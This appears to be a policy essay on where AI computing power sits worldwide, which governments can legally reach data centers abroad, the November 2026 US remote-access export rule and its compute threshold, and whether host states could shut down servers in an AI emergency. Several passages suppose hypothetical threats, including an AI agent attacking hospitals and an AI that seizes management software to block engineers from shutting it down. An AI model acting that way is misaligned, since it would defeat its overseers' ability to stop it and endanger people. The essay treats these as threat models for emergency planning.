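According to Epoch AI's count of chips, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The figure includes chips in the United States and doesn't show where the chips are. The estimates of Chinese ownership also leave out smuggled chips, which a government would have the most trouble tracing to an owner.

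Researchers at Oxford surveyed nine American, Chinese and European cloud companies and found 132 cloud regions with AI chips, in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only country in South America with one, and South Africa the only one in Africa. So a dangerous system running on AI chips in Kenya or Chile at the time would probably not have been on servers that one of those nine companies rented to the public.

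The census omits smaller providers and Oracle, whose Batam site is among the largest in Indonesia. Together with Epoch AI's figures, it suggests that the big American companies control most AI computing worldwide, but that their share in any one host country could be anywhere from almost none to nearly all.

### How American and Chinese law reach abroad

A country has authority over what happens on its territory. Under the nationality principle, international law also lets it regulate its citizens and companies when they act abroad. A Microsoft data center in Malaysia is therefore subject to Malaysian law, and also to American law because Microsoft is an American company.

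Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have laws requiring their companies to hand over data stored in other countries. The main American one is the CLOUD Act of 2018. These laws give governments access to data, but not the power to shut down the computers that hold it. The export-control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 shows that the US government can find a legal basis for more drastic action when it wants one. But that directive targeted an American developer, and ordering the closure of a whole cloud region in another country would be a much larger step.

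China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to assist state intelligence work. Its Data Security Law of 2021 bars them from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. If an attack came from Alibaba's servers in Johor, the company might be free to close the attacker's account but not to send Malaysia logs stored in Hangzhou without that approval.

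American law creates a similar obstacle, because it generally stops US providers from giving foreign governments the content of customers' communications unless the request comes through a treaty or a special agreement. At the end of 2025, only Britain and Australia had a special agreement in force. A Kenyan official might therefore persuade an American cloud company to suspend an account within an hour, but wait months to see its contents.

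A company can answer to several governments at once. Tan cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips at a YTL data center in Johor on behalf of Alibaba. If that is correct, Malaysia had authority over the data center and YTL, Singapore over Speedmatrix's parent company, and China over Alibaba. The United States had leverage through the supply of chips. Whether any of these governments could have stopped the machines would depend on enforcement power, company cooperation and existing international agreements, the factors Richardson and colleagues list for data centers generally.

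### The US restrictions of November 2026

Until November 2026, American export controls left a large gap because Chinese companies could rent advanced chips that could not be shipped to them without a license. The license requirement had applied since 2023 to any company headquartered in China, even if it was located elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, confirmed this in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But the bureau had said in opinions from 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

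The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, narrows the gap in two ways. First, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center in any country now needs a license if they know the data center will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Second, anyone supplying advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil needs a license, whoever the customers are. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the second requirement if the supplier reports the transaction.

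The limit for a "significant" amount is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), at one data center or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the limit in H100s is:

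12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760 chips

The H100s allowed under the limit would draw 1.3 megawatts, at about 1.66 kilowatts each with cooling. A tenant that filled an 18-megawatt lease with H100s and rented them all to Chinese companies would reach about 14 times the limit. Someone running a stolen model on 16 H100s would use about 2% of it. The limit makes sense for a rule meant to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models, but it would not catch many of the small deployments that could cause an emergency.

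Data centers that were already over the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The recommendation systems of online shops and social media are exempt. The bureau is taking public comments until January 19, so the details may change. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable.

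The bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip controls and a lower standing in the export-control system. That gives Malaysia's government a reason to watch its data centers more closely. The rule may supply some of the information the government needs, because data centers must now check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Malaysian law doesn't require these ownership records, but once they exist, Malaysia's cybersecurity agency could demand them during an attack. The records would show whether a customer had a Chinese parent company, but little about its software.

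### What trade controls can do in hours

The US Commerce Department can impose trade controls very quickly. Its November listing of Megaspeed and six other companies applied from the day it was filed, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026), a Japanese news report. The department can also impose an immediate license requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022.

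A ban on new chip supply takes effect in hours, but a data center may not need new chips for a year or more. Any quick effect on installed machines would have to come from other companies, such as a landlord ending a lease. DayOne was still moving to end its lease with Speedmatrix in early December.

Preparing a listing also takes far longer than announcing it. EconoTimes reports that Commerce opened its Megaspeed inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. The same-day listing therefore followed well over a year of work. An AI emergency would not leave time for that much work, so a listing could come quickly enough only if the suspect company was already under investigation.

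Over months, trade controls could change who runs the sites. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, quotes a property consultant in Johor who expects that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers will struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". That is one anonymous opinion, but the exemption for US companies clearly favors them. If their share of Johor grows, more of its servers will belong to companies that the US government can contact directly. But Chinese customers may move to smaller providers or to non-American chips, where US law has less reach.

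### Does it matter whether the host state can act?

There is a good case that a host state's weakness matters little. Five American companies own most AI computing power. They have security staff on duty at all hours and can close a single account without shutting down a building. They would have a strong interest in stopping an agent attacking hospitals from their servers. Richardson and colleagues describe operators as a means of governing AI abroad, and cite earlier proposals that operators keep records, verify AI companies' commitments and enforce rules. On this view, a Kenyan official without inspectors mainly needs a contact at Microsoft, and money for emergency capacity would do more good elsewhere.

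The argument works well for an ordinary customer of a large cloud company, but it is weaker when the company refuses to cooperate. Zservers, a Russia-based hosting company, rented servers to ransomware gangs. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned it on February 11, 2025, but its servers in Amsterdam went offline when Dutch police seized 127 of them that week, after investigating for more than a year. In a country whose police couldn't do that, the servers might have kept running despite the sanctions.

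An owner can also lose control of its own machines. On October 4, 2021, a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centers from one another and from the internet. The failure also disabled the tools engineers normally used to fix such problems, so the company had to send people to the sites, where its physical security slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours, even though nobody was trying to keep the engineers out. An AI system that had taken over a company's management software might deliberately block them, and local staff and the host state's police would then be best placed to help.

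A stolen model creates a different problem, because there may be no owner to call. The thief could rent a few servers under a false name or install them in a small local data center. The five largest American companies have a 71% share of AI computing, but someone hiding a dangerous system would have good reason to use the other 29%, so those companies can probably help in fewer of these cases than their share suggests.

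The hardest case may be an owner that answers to a rival government. If the United States asked a Chinese cloud company to shut down its Johor region because of an AI attack, the Chinese government might suspect that the emergency was a pretext. It has already called the November restrictions "economic coercion", according to EconoTimes. It would have its own reasons to stop a truly dangerous system, but it would want evidence, and each side might hesitate to show the other its logs. Malaysia trades with both countries and has legal authority over the building. Its inspectors might be the only ones both governments would accept, if they were competent enough to be believed.

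Responders should usually call the owner first, but the host state's capacity has some value even when the owner cooperates. If a company in Seattle reports that it has shut down every server in a Malaysian data hall, someone in Malaysia has to check. The host state matters most when the owner doesn't cooperate. Those cases are probably a small share of incidents but a large share of the ones that are hard to stop.

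### The host states' objection

Governments have reason to dislike acting through companies even when it works, because it leaves decisions about computers on their territory to a foreign company or its home government, which may care little about the local consequences. If an American order closed a cloud region in Querétaro, Mexican banks would lose service, and Mexican officials might learn of it from the banks' customers.

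Latin America has seen this on a small scale. In October 2019 the software company Adobe announced that it would deactivate every account in Venezuela to comply with a US executive order against the country's government. Designers and newspapers uninvolved in the dispute would have lost their software. Adobe reversed the decision three weeks later, after the US government gave it a license to continue.

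American policy can also change abruptly. At a briefing on November 20, 2026, President Trump said the United States would not let data centers be built abroad, arguing that China would end up with all of them. He promised "tremendous penalties" for companies but gave no details and said he hadn't briefed his own officials, EconoTimes reports. Two days earlier, Malaysia had told its data centers to follow the new American rule. Its government could reasonably doubt whether Washington would consider Malaysian interests in an emergency.

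Full independence isn't realistic for most of these countries. The Oxford researchers give their highest sovereignty rating only to countries where domestically owned cloud companies run the data centers. In their census, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualified. Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services that promise more local control, but Stanford HAI, an AI institute, finds that these often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. Even domestic companies would probably need foreign hardware. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had GPU information.

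Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence" instead, in which a country maps what it depends on at each level of the technology, spreads its purchases among suppliers and relies on alliances. The map would be the most useful part in an emergency, because officials could use it to see which companies to call. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, argues that such arrangements need some physical capacity behind them, because whoever controls the computing can otherwise ignore the rules when they matter most. It proposes that countries pool computing power. The capacity to stop a data center costs much less, and consists mostly of legal authority to enter and a few trained people who can switch off the power.

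A host state could also require cloud companies, as a condition of a building permit or tax incentive, to warn the national incident-response team before shutting down a region on a foreign government's order, or immediately afterward if there is no time. It could also ask for a contact at headquarters with the authority to suspend an account at night. The largest companies already have such people on duty, so this would be a small burden for them.
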